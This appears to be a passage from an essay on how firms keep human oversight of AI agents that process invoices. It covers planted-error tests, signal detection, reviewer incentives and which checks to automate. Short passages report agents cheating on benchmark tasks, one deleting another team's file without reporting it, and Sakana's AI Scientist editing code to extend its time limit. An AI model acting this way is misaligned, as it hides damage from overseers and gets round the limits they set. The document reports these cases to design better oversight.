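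The two experiments suggest that a person who knows something the system doesn't should give it that fact and let it recalculate, rather than overrule its answer. A merchant may know that demand is about to rise without being good at calculating how many parts each store needs. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### What an adjustment costs

A person with a true and relevant fact can still make a forecast worse. Kesavan and colleagues show why with a short derivation. Let ε be the algorithm's error and η the person's adjustment. The error that remains is ε + η, and its variance is

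var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The middle term is never negative, so adjustments that vary always add some noise. If they don't change the average error much, they improve accuracy only when cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η), so they must cancel enough of the algorithm's errors to outweigh the noise they add.

Suppose a forecast is always 10 units too high or 10 too low, equally often, and a merchant always moves it by 10. If she picks the right direction, the error disappears, but if she picks the wrong one, it doubles to 20. Her squared error is then 0 or 400, compared with 100 if she leaves the forecast alone, so she has to be right more than 75% of the time to reduce the average squared error. If she moves the forecast by only 5, she has to be right more than 62.5% of the time. The merchants in the experiment had a covariance of about −2,065, well below the −1,181 threshold for improving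 the forecasts.

Planners who forecast demand for manufacturers and retailers have a more mixed record. They typically start with a software forecast and adjust it in a meeting, using news about promotions, customers or the weather. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies and found that the adjustments improved average accuracy in three of them. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones (below the median size for that company and direction of adjustment) often did harm. An earlier working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), reports how often the planners moved the forecast in the right direction.

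| Adjustment | Right direction, three manufacturers | Right direction, one retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Small, upward | 55% | 36% |
| Large, upward | 74% | 61% |
| Small, downward | 63% | 77% |
| Large, downward | 79% | 82% |

The retailer's planners did worse than chance when they made small upward adjustments. The working paper treats the size of an adjustment as a rough sign of how reliable the planner thought the information was. For example, a planner who has just heard that a customer is leaving will make a large cut, while one who thinks the forecast looks a little low will raise it slightly. Optimism probably made the upward changes worse.

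Even a successful adjustment doesn't prove that the planner had information the software lacked. The retailer's software was less accurate than repeating the previous week's sales, so a planner could have improved on its forecasts without any special information. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products, and the paper found little evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked. They seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead.

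### Judges who read the same report

Bail judges decide whether a defendant goes free until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 62 bail judges in an American city where the law allows them to consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm estimates this risk and recommends release or detention. Across 37,855 cases, the judges overrode 54% of its recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release.

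The court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so the researchers could estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and about 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges chose their overrides no better than chance. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points.

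These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, so they all had the same kinds of facts that the algorithm did not use, such as whether a defendant was homeless or showed signs of mental illness. The better judges had no more years of experience than the others, and they used the algorithm's own inputs in much the same way. The two groups seem to have differed in which outside facts they acted on. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

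Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence about the judges' reasons is only suggestive. Still, it is a warning against assuming that people who have the context will use it well, or that they learn to just by staying in the job. Bail judges get poor feedback, since a judge who detains someone never finds out whether that person would have come back to court. A supervisor who stops a payment may likewise never learn whether it would have caused trouble.

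Radiologists read chest X-rays more accurately when they had the patient's clinical history, but not, on average, when they had an AI's predictions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested 227 radiologists with and without each, and scored their readings against the combined opinion of five specialists. The AI's predictions were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but the radiologists gave them too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own impression as independent evidence, even though both came from the same X-ray.

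For the same reason, a supervisor who has read only the agent's file adds more by contributing something she learned elsewhere than by agreeing with it. However, the radiologists knew how to use a patient's history because interpreting it is part of their training. The experiment doesn't show whether a radiologist who had stopped reading X-rays would benefit as much from the history.

### Whether context outlasts technique

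One hopeful view is that people who lose their technical skill keep their knowledge of context. George Mason University similarly concludes from the car-parts trial that firms should collect the private information people have and add it to the algorithm's calculations. By this reasoning, the former accountant may forget how to depreciate a roof but still know which suppliers the site manager is arguing with, because she never learned that from a ledger.

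Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues are more pessimistic in a 2026 paper on managers' practical wisdom, or phronesis, which people develop through first-hand experience, reflection and dealing with others. According to the University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026), they argue that managers under time pressure may use AI as a shortcut, stop asking questions and stop learning from what happens around them. They would then lose their understanding of employees and customers as well as their technical knowledge. In Dunham's interview with him, *AI can solve the problem. But what happens to the manager?* (2026), Lindebaum gives the example of a manager who asks a chatbot how to solve a problem instead of talking to the people involved.

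The paper is a theoretical argument about managers who consult chatbots, so applying it to people who supervise agents is an extrapolation. It also describes how judgment may improve when managers know they will have to justify a decision, because they may use AI to challenge their own assumptions and learn from working out what it can't explain. A supervisor with a long queue and her name on every approval faces both time pressure and accountability.

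The two views conflict less if we ask where a person's outside facts come from. The car-parts buyers could keep talking to suppliers because that was still part of their job. An accountant may pick up outside facts only while doing a task, as when she phones the site manager to ask which building a bill is for and he mentions the leak. Once the agent takes the building from the purchase order, she has no reason to phone, so she would lose this source of information on the day the agent started, long before she forgot any tax law.

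What she already knows also goes out of date faster than a skill does. If she remembers the roofer as reliable from jobs he did three years ago, she may be more willing to pay him than someone who doesn't know him would be. Lindebaum's worry is therefore most convincing for supervisors who met their contacts through the task, and the hopeful view is most convincing for those who have another reason to keep meeting people. A firm can give the supervisor such a reason, for example by keeping her in the weekly site meeting.

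The ability to see that a fact matters probably fades unevenly. Everyone knows what a leak is, but seeing why the insurer's payment matters takes accounting knowledge. A deskilled supervisor is therefore more likely to miss its significance, and someone who never prepared an accounting entry is even more likely to miss it.

### When the agent can read the email

Whether a fact counts as a broken leg depends on what the machine can access. The AI in the radiology experiment worked without patients' histories because privacy law and logistics make them hard to obtain for training. An agent with access to a firm's email, meetings and records could find many facts that only the staff know today.

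| Fact about the roofing job | Where it is | Could an agent with this access use it? |
|---|---|---|
| The roofer has agreed to a discount | An email to the purchasing manager | Yes, if it searches for the supplier |
| "That roof still isn't right" | The recording of a staff meeting | Only if it connects the remark with this invoice |
| The firm is withholding payment | An unrecorded telephone call | No |
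| Rain is coming in above the loading door | Nobody has looked yet | No |

As the agent's access widens, the supervisor no longer has to supply facts like the first two. Instead, she has to judge whether the agent found them and drew the right conclusions, a correctness check that may need the skill she has lost. The last two facts still need a person who talks to the roofer or walks through the warehouse, but that person doesn't have to be an accountant.

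Access to a database doesn't guarantee that the agent has the fact, either. The tool in Allegheny County was connected to the right databases but still received zeros from them. A supervisor who assumes that the agent has read everything may not mention what she knows. A list of the sources the agent opened for each invoice would help her avoid that assumption.

Wider access may also change how people communicate. Staff who know that an agent reads their messages may prefer to discuss sensitive disputes by phone, which would leave the agent without some of the most important facts. A firm may decide that an agent that pays invoices should not read private messages. The agent then depends on people to tell it what those messages contain.

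### Asking for facts before showing the answer

A firm can make the missing-context check depend less on what the supervisor happens to remember. The procedure below draws on the field studies, but they support its steps only indirectly.

1. **Ask for outside facts first.** Before the supervisor sees the agent's answer, ask her, "Do you know anything about this supplier, job or payment that isn't in the file? Who else might?" Once she has seen a confident answer, automation bias may keep her from looking for reasons to doubt it.
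2. **Require a stated fact for each override.** She writes down what she knows, how she knows it and what it changes. "The price seems high" is a good reason to make a telephone call, but not to change the payment.
3. **Give the fact to the agent.** It then reworks the entry or the payment, and she checks that it has used the fact.
4. **Track the results.** Record whether the fact was true and whether the override helped. Also record any payment the firm later regrets because of something a member of staff already knew.

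Requiring a stated fact separates broken-leg cases from vague impressions, which seem to have spoiled many of the planners' and judges' decisions. The rule can also exclude sound judgments, because an experienced person can be right about a supplier without being able to say why. Letting her delay the payment while she makes enquiries gives her time to look for a fact that supports her impression.

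If the firm asks about all 200 invoices, she will soon answer "no" without thinking. It could instead ask only about large bills, new suppliers and unusual jobs. The merchants' gains came mainly from high-earning and new products, so these are sensible places to start.

It will take a long time to learn much about her general judgment from the results. Angelova and colleagues had at least 100 cases for every judge and found most of the estimates for individual judges too imprecise to be reliable. A firm with a dozen overrides a year can learn more by reading each one. When a payment goes wrong, the firm should ask whether the supervisor had the decisive fact. If she didn't, she needs more contact with the people who have such facts. If she had it and didn't mention it, she may not have seen why it mattered.

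In the roof case, the supervisor first sees the contractor's name, the job and the amount. She knows of no problem, because she hasn't spoken to the site manager for months, but she names him as someone who might know of one. He replies with a description of the leak. She enters this as her reason and holds the payment, which takes no accounting skill. She asks the firm's lawyer whether the contract allows the firm to withhold all 18,000 euros over one leak.

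The site manager's reply also mentions that the insurer is covering half the cost. She may leave this out if she enters only what seems relevant, since it has nothing to do with the leak. She should copy in his whole reply, because the agent could not have found out about the insurer on its own and may well be able to record the payment once she tells it.

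## Testing what a particular supervisor still catches

To find out what its own former accountant still notices, a firm can plant known errors in the agent's real work and see whether she catches them. It can't learn this from studies of pilots, doctors and lay people. Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that a missed one should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

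Because the four judgments depend on different knowledge, each needs its own planted errors.

| Judgment | Planted error | What counts as catching it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness check | The agent books an improvement as a repair | She questions the tax category |
| Compliance check | A job for 9,000 euros has only one quote | She reports the missing quote |
| Authorization | A payment run includes a deposit nobody asked for | She asks who requested it |
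| Missing-context check | The agent's file omits a complaint that staff know about | She, or someone she asks, mentions the complaint |

The missing-context error is the hardest to plant, because the fact has to be absent from the file but available to the supervisor. The firm can withhold a real complaint from the agent, so no colleague has to invent a dispute and lie about it.

The test could run as follows:

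1. An accountant who still does the work prepares the errors, and another confirms that each one is wrong.
2. They also pick sound invoices that look suspicious, such as a large bill for a genuine repair. Without these, she could score well by questioning every large bill.
3. The firm puts both into her ordinary queue at irregular intervals. It blocks the planted payments, so that nothing happens if she approves one.
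4. She gives a reason for each objection. If she stops the roofing payment because the price seems high, she has prevented the payment but has not caught the tax error.
5. The firm counts hits and false alarms separately for each judgment. An accountant checks her objections to real invoices, since some will be correct.
6. The firm tells her about each planted error soon after her decision. If she missed it, she looks again, knowing that the invoice contains a mistake.
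7. The firm repeats the test with new errors of similar difficulty, at the same rate, so that it can compare her scores over time.

The firm most needs to know which kinds of error she still catches, and a combined score would hide this. If she catches 19 of 20 missing quotes and 5 of 20 wrong tax categories, her overall hit rate is 60%, which is far from her actual rate on either kind of error.

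### Lost skill or reluctance to object

Signal detection theory assumes that every invoice gives the supervisor some impression of how wrong it looks. Faulty invoices look more wrong on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. She objects when the impression passes a certain point, called her criterion. The sensitivity index, d′, measures how far apart the two groups look to her, regardless of where she sets her criterion.

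Suppose a supervisor reviews 1,000 invoices, of which 20 are faulty. At first she catches 90% of the faulty invoices and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, so her sensitivity is d′ = z(90%) − z(10%) = 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.56. A year later she catches only 60%. Her false-alarm rate helps explain the drop.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Faults missed | Sound invoices flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
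| At first | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 2 | 98 |
| A year later, less able to tell them apart | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 8 | 98 |
| A year later, more reluctant to object | 60% | 1% | 2.56 | 8 | 10 |

In both later cases she misses eight faults instead of two. If her index has fallen, she may need practice preparing entries, or the firm may need to give the judgment to someone else. If she has become reluctant to object, more practice would probably do little, and the firm should ask why she approves invoices that look wrong to her. The reason may be a long queue or a manager who complains about delays.

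A lower index doesn't prove that she has lost skill, because a tired person who skims the file will also find it harder to tell faulty invoices from sound ones. The second look in step 6 helps separate the two explanations.

### Why override rates and confidence are poor substitutes

How often a supervisor overrules the agent is a poor measure of how many faults she misses, though firms may prefer it because their software already records it. In the example, she first flags 116 invoices (18 faulty and 98 sound) and, after losing skill, 110 (12 faulty and 98 sound). The number of missed faults quadruples, but her override rate falls only from 11.6% to 11.0% because most of her objections are false alarms.

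The override rate also depends on how often the agent goes wrong, which can vary widely. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often agents built on 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

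The table shows what would happen if one supervisor reviewed 1,000 runs by each of four agents and had a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate with every agent.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Runs she flags | Share of her flags that are right | Cheating runs she misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 106 | 7% | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 164 | 44% | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 249 | 67% | 19 |
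| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 602 | 94% | 63 |

Her override rate ranges from 11% to 60%, although her judgment is the same in every row. Three of these models come from Google, so even switching between one company's models could change the rate severalfold. The cheating rates come from test scenarios and will not match those for invoices, but a firm should expect the rate of faults to change when it changes its agent. If her override rate falls after an update, the agent may have improved or she may have stopped checking. Mitchell and colleagues warn that less disagreement can be a sign of growing acquiescence.

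They also suggest tracking review time and whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. These records can prompt a closer look, but a supervisor can spend ten minutes on an invoice and still not know what makes a roof count as an improvement.

Her confidence is no better a substitute, because people can feel sure when they are wrong, as the medical students who read misleading AI explanations often did. But the firm can ask how sure she is of each decision and compare her answers with her results on the planted errors. If she is right 95% of the time when she says she is certain about a missing quote, but 60% of the time when she says so about a tax category, the firm can rely on her confidence about missing quotes but not about tax categories.

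### How many errors to plant

A supervisor who catches 16 of 20 planted errors has an 80% hit rate on the test, but luck affects which errors she caught. The Wilson interval, a standard measure of uncertainty for a proportion, gives a plausible range for her underlying hit rate.

| Planted errors caught | 95% interval for the hit rate |
|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 38% to 96% |
| 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% |
| 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% |
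| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 160 of 200 | 74% to 85% |

Planting 20 errors for each of the four judgments lets a firm detect large differences between them. If a supervisor catches 19 of 20 missing quotes but only 5 of 20 wrong tax categories, the 95% intervals for her catch rates are 76% to 99% and 11% to 47%, so she is clearly better at catching missing quotes. Dividing 20 errors among all four judgments leaves only five for each, which is almost useless.

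Gradual decline is harder to detect. Suppose she catches 18 of 20 errors this year and 12 of 20 next year. If her ability had stayed the same, the chance of a difference at least that large would be about 6% by Fisher's exact test. The firm should treat the result as a reason to test her again soon. If she had caught 36 of 40 and then 24 of 40, the chance would be below 1%.

The index can't be calculated from a perfect score, because z is infinite for a rate of 100% or 0%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) uses a common correction that replaces a perfect hit rate with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of faulty items. A supervisor who catches all 20 errors is then given a hit rate of 97.5%. The correction makes the index calculable but adds no information about the supervisor, and 20 out of 20 is still compatible with a true hit rate of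 84%.

Small firms need months to test a supervisor this way. If the agent handles about 46 invoices a week, and the firm adds one planted error a week for each type of judgment, the planted errors make up 8% of her queue. After 20 weeks, the firm has 20 results for each type. Planting more errors would be faster, but it would test her under conditions unlike her ordinary work.

### Why rare faults are easier to miss

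People miss more faults when faults are rare. In a 2005 study, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search mock X-ray images of baggage for forbidden objects. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing such an object fell from 50% to 1%. People also spent less time searching, as the Association for Psychological Science reports in a profile of Wolfe.

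Caruso and colleagues combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people shifted their criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations towards answering that nothing was there (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1). Their sensitivity didn't change reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. Novices and professionals didn't differ reliably, so a supervisor who kept all her skill would probably still be affected.

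Part of this shift makes sense for someone who wants to make few mistakes. With the original index of 2.56 and 20 faults in 1,000 invoices, the accountant would make about 100 mistakes at her original criterion, 98 of them false alarms. By standard signal detection arithmetic, she could cut the total to about 14 by objecting only when she was nearly certain, but she would then miss 12 of the 20 faults. That makes sense only if a false alarm costs the firm as much as a missed fault. The firm can counteract the shift by telling her how many false alarms it will accept to catch one more fault.

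A supervisor may also miss rare kinds of fault more often than common ones. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs analysed a game in which players searched bags for 78 illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted an item 92% of the time if it appeared in more than 1% of cases, but only 27% of the time if it appeared in less than 0.15%. So a supervisor who often finds missing quotes may still overlook an unauthorized payment if one comes up only every two years.

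The effect doesn't appear in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy. Rarity may increase misses less for obvious faults, such as a missing document, than for a plausible but wrong tax category. Most of the evidence comes from people searching images, so the size of the effect in document review is uncertain.

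A test in which half the invoices are faulty will probably overestimate what a firm's supervisor catches at work. It can still measure her sensitivity, but to estimate how many faults she misses in practice, the firm would have to mix a few planted errors into a queue of mostly sound invoices.

### Paying someone to look for errors that seldom occur

Reviewing an AI's work takes effort, and reviewers find errors less often as the AI improves. If a firm rewards people for accurate results, it has to pay them more to stay careful as the AI becomes more reliable. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a firm may then rationally delay adopting the AI, accept its occasional failures without review, or choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

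Yin, Su and Li (2026) extend the argument in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If the agent errs with probability p and the reviewer corrects a share q of its errors, the final result is right with probability 1 − p(1 − q). When p is tiny, the result is almost always right whatever the reviewer does.

In their simplest example, the reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1 and corrects a share e of the agent's errors. The effort costs her e²/2 euros per invoice, and the firm pays her R euros for each correct result. If p is the agent's error rate, a little more effort increases her expected pay at the rate R × p and her cost at the rate e, so she chooses e = R × p. To have her correct 80% of the errors, the firm must pay R = 0.8/p, which doubles each time the error rate halves.

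| Agent's error rate | Pay needed for each correct invoice |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8 euros |
| 1% | 80 euros |
| 0.1% | 800 euros |

Her effort costs her only 32 cents per invoice in every row. The pay is so high because nearly all of it rewards the agent's accuracy. Yin and colleagues prove that no payment rule based only on accuracy avoids the problem. A more complex rule may slow the increase, but the pay still grows without limit as errors become rarer. Random spot checks don't help either, because the agent will usually have got the checked invoices right by itself.

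They propose paying a bonus for planted errors. If the firm plants errors in a share r of invoices and pays b euros for each one she corrects, she chooses effort e = r × b, regardless of how reliable the agent is. With errors planted in 5% of invoices, a bonus of 16 euros produces the same 80% effort and costs an average of 64 cents per invoice, plus the cost of preparing the errors.

The argument rests on theory and simulations, and the model leaves out much of what motivates a salaried accountant. She may check carefully because she is proud of her work or legally responsible for it. The Wharton article asserts that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails, and the behavior of the accountants who stopped examining their software's tax reports is consistent with that. Rewards can help somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal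 rewards improved detection of rare targets, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward.

The model also assumes that a reviewer never spoils a sound result. In an office, a supervisor who earned 16 euros for each planted error she caught could collect every bonus by objecting to every invoice, so the firm would have to deduct money for false alarms or limit them. A larger bonus will make her study an entry longer, but that won't help if she no longer knows how a repair differs from an improvement.

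### Objections to planted errors

Planted errors may differ from real ones. Someone who prepares a fault may make it more obvious than the agent would, or choose only the kinds of fault that people already know about. Yin and colleagues suggest altering correct outputs and reusing errors that the agent made and someone later corrected. Reused errors look natural, but a firm has them only because someone noticed them, so they may be easier to find than the errors still hidden in its books.

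An outside accountant can look for those hidden errors by rechecking a random sample of approved invoices, but this is slow. In the example where the supervisor's hit rate has fallen to 60%, eight of the 890 invoices she approves are faulty, so rechecking 100 of them would find about one faulty invoice. Rechecking can't replace planted errors, but each fault it finds is a good model for the next errors to plant.

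Reviewers may also recognize the tests. Yin and colleagues argue that a reviewer should generally have to check the output to tell that an error was planted, in which case she has done her job. But an unfamiliar supplier or an odd file date might also give the test away, and she would then catch planted errors while missing real ones. When she objects, the firm can ask whether she thinks the error was planted. If she is usually right, the firm should change how it prepares the tests. It should also require her to treat every suspected test as a real error, so that she doesn't ignore a real fraud she mistakes for a test.

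Airports have used planted errors on a large scale through Threat Image Projection, a system that inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. If the screener spots it, the machine immediately identifies it as a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, report that many countries require the system, and that screeners whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must take remedial training. The system's use shows that an organisation can test people during real work, but it does not by itself show that testing helps them catch more real weapons.

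Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets have that benefit. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among similar shapes. Real targets appeared in 10% of 250 trials, and students received no feedback on those trials. When the researchers added 50 trials with known targets and showed the answer after each, students found more of the real targets, whether the extra trials were spread out or grouped. False alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment with 32 students, the hit rate on real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

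The benefit did not extend to other kinds of target. When participants searched for both T and O but all the planted targets were one letter, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that planted targets drew people's attention to similar shapes without making them search more items. If this also holds for invoices, planting only invoices with missing quotes would not help a supervisor catch unauthorized payments. Planting would help least with missing-context faults, because each involves a different fact.

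Other evidence on this benefit is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to keep people from missing rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. A firm that mainly wants to catch more errors, and doesn't need to measure one person's ability, might do as well with a second reviewer.

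Bainbridge's warning that operators would stop trusting a system with artificial failures is harder to answer. She cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer only added work. A supervisor who distrusts her agent might similarly redo every invoice. The firm can reduce this risk by telling her in advance that it plants errors and identifying each one afterwards, so she doesn't blame the agent for them.

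However, some loss of trust may be what makes planted errors work. Becker and colleagues conclude from their last experiment that the benefit comes from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone. A supervisor who expects more errors will look harder, but she may also object too often. Her false-alarm rate will show whether she does, which is another reason to record it. The firm should also keep planting errors after the first test, because her hit rate may fall again if she learns the tests have stopped.

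Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they were told after every trial whether they had been right, probably because most of the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. The firm should therefore tell her about each planted error but avoid telling her she was right every time she passes a sound invoice.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the results to judge performance. A supervisor who fears for her job has a reason to learn the signs of a planted error, or to ask colleagues which planted errors they have seen. Before the first test, the firm should agree with her on who will see the scores and what will happen if she scores poorly, such as preparing tax entries herself for a month or passing those entries to someone else.

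## Deciding which judgments to leave with the supervisor

Once a firm has tested its supervisor, it knows roughly how reliable she is at each judgment. It still has to work out what her judgment adds, because she may be good at a check that a program does just as well, or poor at one that nobody else can do.

The hypothetical invoice firm illustrates the difference (all figures are invented). Each year, 40 of its larger jobs lack the second quote that its purchasing rule requires, and the firm overpays by 300 euros on each. The supervisor catches 90% of them, which saves 10,800 euros. Then the firm installs a program that catches 95%, so only two faulty jobs a year get through. If she catches 90% of those, she saves another 540 euros, but checking all 300 jobs that the rule covers takes her ten hours, which cost the firm 400 euros. Her check is now barely worth doing, because it saves the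 firm only 140 euros a year after the cost of her time, even though she is as reliable as before.

Undocumented disputes are the opposite case. Ten times a year, staff know of a dispute that appears in no record, and the firm loses 2,000 euros each time it pays a disputed bill. If the supervisor hears of three, her hit rate is only 30%, but the program can't catch any, so she saves the firm 6,000 euros.

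If a machine check catches a share m of the faults and the supervisor catches a share h of the rest, she catches an additional h × (1 − m) of all faults. The firm has to measure h on the faults that the machine misses, which may be harder to catch than average. It also has to subtract the harm from her mistaken objections. Gaube and colleagues' most demanding standard for oversight is synergy, where people correct the AI's errors but leave its sound work alone, so that the two together do better than either would separately.

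### Five choices

For each judgment, the firm can choose among five arrangements:

- Keep it with the supervisor if she catches faults that nothing else catches, and if they cost more than her time and false alarms. This works best for a small number of decisions, because her attention runs out.
- Support her if she understands the question but lacks a fact, such as the total already paid to a supplier. This adds little delay. It helps much less when she lacks the skill, and she may trust the support when it is wrong.
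- Give it to a machine check if someone can state the rule precisely and the computer can read the relevant facts. Each check then costs almost nothing, but a mistake in the rule affects every invoice.
- Send it to a practising specialist if it takes current expertise. The firm pays a fee and has to wait for the answer.
- Forbid the agent to take the action if a mistake would be large and irreversible, and nobody can judge the action well enough in time. An employee can still do it by hand.

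Instructing an agent not to do something may not be enough to prevent it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a test of the AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI built in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. A firm that doesn't want its agent to pay into unverified bank accounts should therefore block such payments in the banking system, where the agent can't change the setting.

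Waiting for a specialist need not delay payment, because the decisions about one invoice have different deadlines. Before the firm pays, someone has to judge whether the payment is authorized, because the firm may be unable to recover the money. But the firm can correct the tax category until it files its return, so it can pay the roofer on time and have an accountant check the entry later. The two-quote rule has the earliest deadline. By the time the bill arrives, the roof is finished and the firm owes the money, so the program should check for quotes before anyone orders the work.

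### When to stop relying on her tax checks

Suppose that 200 of the firm's bills each year are for building work or equipment, and the agent puts 20 of them in the wrong tax category. Each error costs 1,500 euros if nobody notices it. An outside accountant charges 60 euros to check a bill and, for simplicity, is always right. The supervisor spends 15 minutes on each bill, which costs 10 euros. She wrongly questions 10% of the 180 sound entries, and the accountant settles every bill she questions. If her hit rate is h, the yearly cost in euros is

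2,000 + 60 × (20h + 18) + 30,000 × (1 − h) = 33,080 − 28,800h

The three terms on the left are her time, the accountant's fees and the losses from errors she misses. The arrangement costs 7,160 euros at a hit rate of 90%, 15,800 at 60% and 25,880 at 25%. Sending all 200 bills straight to the accountant costs 12,000 euros, so the firm should do that once her hit rate falls below about 73%.

Even at 25%, her check is better than no check, which would cost 30,000 euros. A firm that compares her only with no check will therefore keep relying on her long after it should have hired the accountant.

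Support from an AI critic might delay the handover. Suppose the critic raises her hit rate from 60% to 80% but doubles her false-alarm rate to 20%. The yearly cost would fall to 11,120 euros, excluding the price of the critic, which is slightly less than the accountant's fee. The firm would have to test whether a critic helps her that much with tax entries.

The answer also depends on how much each error costs. If each wrong category cost only 150 euros, the firm would lose 3,000 euros a year by checking nothing, which is less than either the supervisor or the accountant would cost. The firm can also only estimate the supervisor's hit rate. If she catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. With a range that wide, the firm should probably use the accountant while it tests her further, because the accountant's fee is predictable and the losses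 from a weak check could be much larger.

### Before, during or after the work

A firm also has to decide when a person should oversee the agent. Passi and Singh compare three practices: steering the agent before it starts, monitoring it as it works, and auditing its work afterwards. They observed biologists and computer scientists who test AI agents on ordinary tasks in a computational biology laboratory.

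An audit has to cover the agent's method as well as its result. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. Instead, it used a single fly. That fly happened to move at about the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and the team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed the agent's steps. Similarly, an invoice agent that books every roof job as a repair will be right until the firm improves a roof, and an auditor has to know the proper method to notice the flaw.

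The records may also be too long to read. In another study that Passi and Singh describe, a system of five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

Monitoring depends on finding a few informative signs. The laboratory's lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. These alternate when a fly walks, so if both lines rise together, something has gone wrong. But the plot can look right when the analysis is wrong. One programming language numbers video frames from zero and another from one, and an agent that overlooks this attaches every label to the wrong frame. Ryo was explaining how to check the analysis, not watching an agent live, so the case is better evidence about how to choose signs than about whether people can keep up with an agent. For authorization,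 the invoice firm can compare the total paid with the limit, which is an excellent sign. It has no equally simple sign that a repair is an improvement.

The difficulty with steering is deciding how much to specify. The team compared sparse instructions with detailed ones that included intermediate steps and background. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse instructions, but the detailed ones cost more to run. Writing detailed instructions also requires someone who can foresee what will go wrong. A deskilled supervisor may not be able to, but the firm can pay the outside accountant to write the instructions once. An instruction such as "If the job changed the roof's material or insulation, refer the bill to the accountant" would apply to every later bill.

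The fieldwork doesn't measure how many errors each of the three practices catches, so it can't be used to rank them. The scientists were also experts who had chosen the tasks themselves and knew what a sound method looked like. A supervisor who has forgotten the method would find the audit much harder than they did.

### The roofing bill from order to tax return

With these choices made, the firm handles the roof job as follows:

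1. Before the firm orders the roof, the program confirms that there are two quotes. The finance manager sets a limit of 18,000 euros, and the agent pays a deposit of 6,000.
2. The roofer's bill for 18,000 euros arrives. The payment system adds the deposit, finds that the total would be 24,000 and holds the payment.
3. Before the supervisor sees what the agent proposes, she asks the site manager about the job. He tells her about the leak and mentions that an insurer is covering half the cost.
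4. She refuses the payment and limits any further payment to 12,000 euros in total, with nothing due until the site manager confirms that the leak is fixed. The firm's lawyer checks that the contract allows this.
5. The roofer fixes the leak, and she approves 12,000 euros.
6. Before the firm files its tax return, the accountant reads the contractor's description and the site manager's full reply, decides whether the job was an improvement, and records the insurer's payment.

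The roofer's email also asked for a deposit on a second building. No purchase order covers the deposit, so the payment system blocks it until the finance manager approves one.

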